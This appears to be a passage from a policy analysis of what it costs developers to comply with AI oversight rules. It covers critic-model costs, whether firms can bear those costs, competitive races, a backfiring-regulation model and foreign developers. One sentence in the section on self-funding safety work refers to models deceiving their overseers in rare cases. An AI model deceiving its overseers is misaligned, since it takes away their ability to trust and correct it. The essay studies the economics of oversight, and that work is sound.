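Engineers' time costs more than the computation, mostly because of false alarms. If the critic wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound changes instead of 5 percent, the total would fall by a third, to about $12 million. A regulator that counted only the cost of computation, which is what Anthropic publishes for its classifiers, would miss most of the total here.

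The cost per flaw also depends on what the developer already does. If its existing review would have caught 32,000 of the 72,000 flaws, the method catches only 40,000 more, at $450 each. If better models made flaws ten times rarer, each one caught would cost about $2,400, even though the method worked as well as before. That might still be cheap if a single flaw could expose a hospital's records, so the regulator also needs an estimate of the harm.

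### Whether developers can bear the cost

The D.C. Circuit's question about what an industry could "bear and survive" is hard to apply to a company whose revenue and spending are both growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These half-year figures are probably unaudited, since a prospectus normally includes audited accounts only for full years.

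If oversight cost 5 percent of that revenue, or about $815 million, the company's operating loss would more than double. But the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than 160 times the assumed cost of oversight. It has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A regulator could call the company rich, unprofitable or heavily committed, depending on which of these figures it used.

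A loss that results from rapid expansion is weak evidence that a developer cannot afford oversight. Otherwise, a company could escape regulation by spending everything it earned on the next model. A better test is whether compliance would force a developer to close or only to expand more slowly. Developers would reply that AI companies fail by falling behind, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making a similar claim about using AI to build better AI. That reply is weaker if the rule also slows the developer's rivals.

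The $4.4 million for testing and audit in the example is about 1 percent of the developer's revenue, but it would be 11 percent for a smaller developer with a tenth of the revenue. A regulator would need accounts from several developers to judge what the industry can afford, and most of Anthropic's main rivals have not published a prospectus. The regulator would need less of this information to apply the "gross disproportion" test.

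The regulator should also ask companies for cost figures, with penalties for false statements. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic described a delay to investors as a business risk and later to the public as a sign of responsibility. Both descriptions can be true, but a company choosing which to emphasise has little reason to calculate the cost carefully.

### Acting alone or together

If only one developer adopts oversight, it may lose customers to cheaper rivals, but a rule makes its rivals pay for oversight too. In the invented example, suppose the developer's profit is $100 million without the new oversight. Suppose also that a third of its existing costs, and all of its oversight costs except testing and audit, vary with its number of customers.

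| Situation (invented figures) | Price change | Customers lost | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new oversight | None | None | $100 million |
| Adopts alone and absorbs the cost | None | None | $82 million |
| Adopts alone and raises its price | +4.5% | 10% | $70 million |
| All must comply and all raise prices | +4.5% | 2% | $94 million |

This developer loses at least $18 million in profit if it adopts the oversight alone, and $6 million if a rule requires it. The oversight costs almost as much under the rule, but users pay for most of it. A cost finding should therefore include both figures, the smaller to show what the developer has to bear and the larger to compare with the harm prevented.

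Delay works similarly. If one developer waits six weeks, its rivals can catch up, but if all developers wait, they keep their relative positions and their customers wait longer for better models.

#### Does voluntary oversight slow only the cautious?

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can do harm if no law requires developers to apply it. Cautious developers adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and build more capable models sooner. Those models attract more investment and speed up research, so the reckless developers pull further ahead and set the direction of the industry.

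Anthropic's own statements support part of this argument. The company warned in its prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Amodei has also written, according to Tech Trenches, that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. That is his own estimate, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety.

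But the argument depends on the safeguard being a large burden. A developer that spends 1 percent more on computation will hardly fall behind. A six-week delay matters more, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But the setback stays at six weeks if everyone continues at the same speed. It grows only if being ahead makes a developer faster, which becomes more likely as AI does more of the research.

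Amodei offers a more hopeful account, in which responsible companies start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that this can happen but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster. Recruitment may spread practices that are cheap and easy to see, but it is a weak reason to expect rivals to copy a long delay.

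#### When a weak rule backfires

A rule can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the final product and the two companies share it:

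*developer's gain = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*

*specialist's gain = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*

Here β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches and β₁ is the final level. The developer's share of revenue is δ, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set how quickly each company's costs rise.

With invented values of *r* = 4, an equal split and *c₀* = *c₁* = 1, the developer brings safety to 1 without a rule, the specialist raises it to 2, and each gains 3. If a rule requires only the specialist to reach 1.9, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, who must reach 1.9 anyway. The developer's gain then rises to 3.8, the specialist's falls to 0.19, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

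If the rule instead requires 1.2 from the developer and 2.3 from the specialist, safety rises to 2.3. The developer gains 3.16 and the specialist 3.39, so both do better than with no rule. Each can invest more because it knows the other must do the same.

The model is a good argument against regulating only the companies that adapt AI models, but it is not evidence that weak rules on developers backfire. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a minimum for the developer alone slightly improved safety in all three uses. The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so it cannot show what happens when several compete.

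#### Safety work that pays for itself

Another objection to the argument for a rule is that good oversight makes a better product. Training models on people's preferences began partly as safety research, and developers adopted it widely because customers liked the results. If critiques catch enough bugs, a developer may save more on repairs than it spends on the critiques.

A regulator should subtract such savings from the cost. In the example, if each of the 40,000 additional flaws would have cost the developer $450 to repair later, the method would pay for itself. Customers reward improvements they notice, but they may never learn that a model has stopped deceiving its overseers in rare cases, so a developer has less commercial reason to pay for that improvement. A safety incident at one company could also damage the whole industry, as Anthropic warned investors, according to Boston 25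 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore benefits from its rivals' oversight but may prefer to let them pay for it. Oversight is most likely to need a law when it mainly benefits people other than the developer's customers.

#### Developers outside the rule

An American rule would not bind every foreign developer, and some of them may offer models without the required oversight. The government could reduce this problem by covering every model sold in the United States, as EPA's emission limits cover imported cars. It would have much less control over models that people can download and run themselves, or over models that foreign companies use only in their own countries.

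How much this matters depends again on whether the rule adds expense or delay. A small computing overhead would barely affect American developers' lead over Chinese ones, which Mathur puts at generally six to 12 months. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build its successor. If all progress stopped during that time, a single wait would use up about a sixth to a half of the lead, and repeated waits could eliminate it. The actual loss would be smaller because other research could continue, and Chinese developers might also progress more slowly if they learn from American models.

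The objection therefore applies strongly to long, repeated delays that only one country imposes, but only weakly to cheap methods of checking a model's work. Developers not bound by the rule could also adopt those methods once regulated companies had made them cheaper, although they would not have to.
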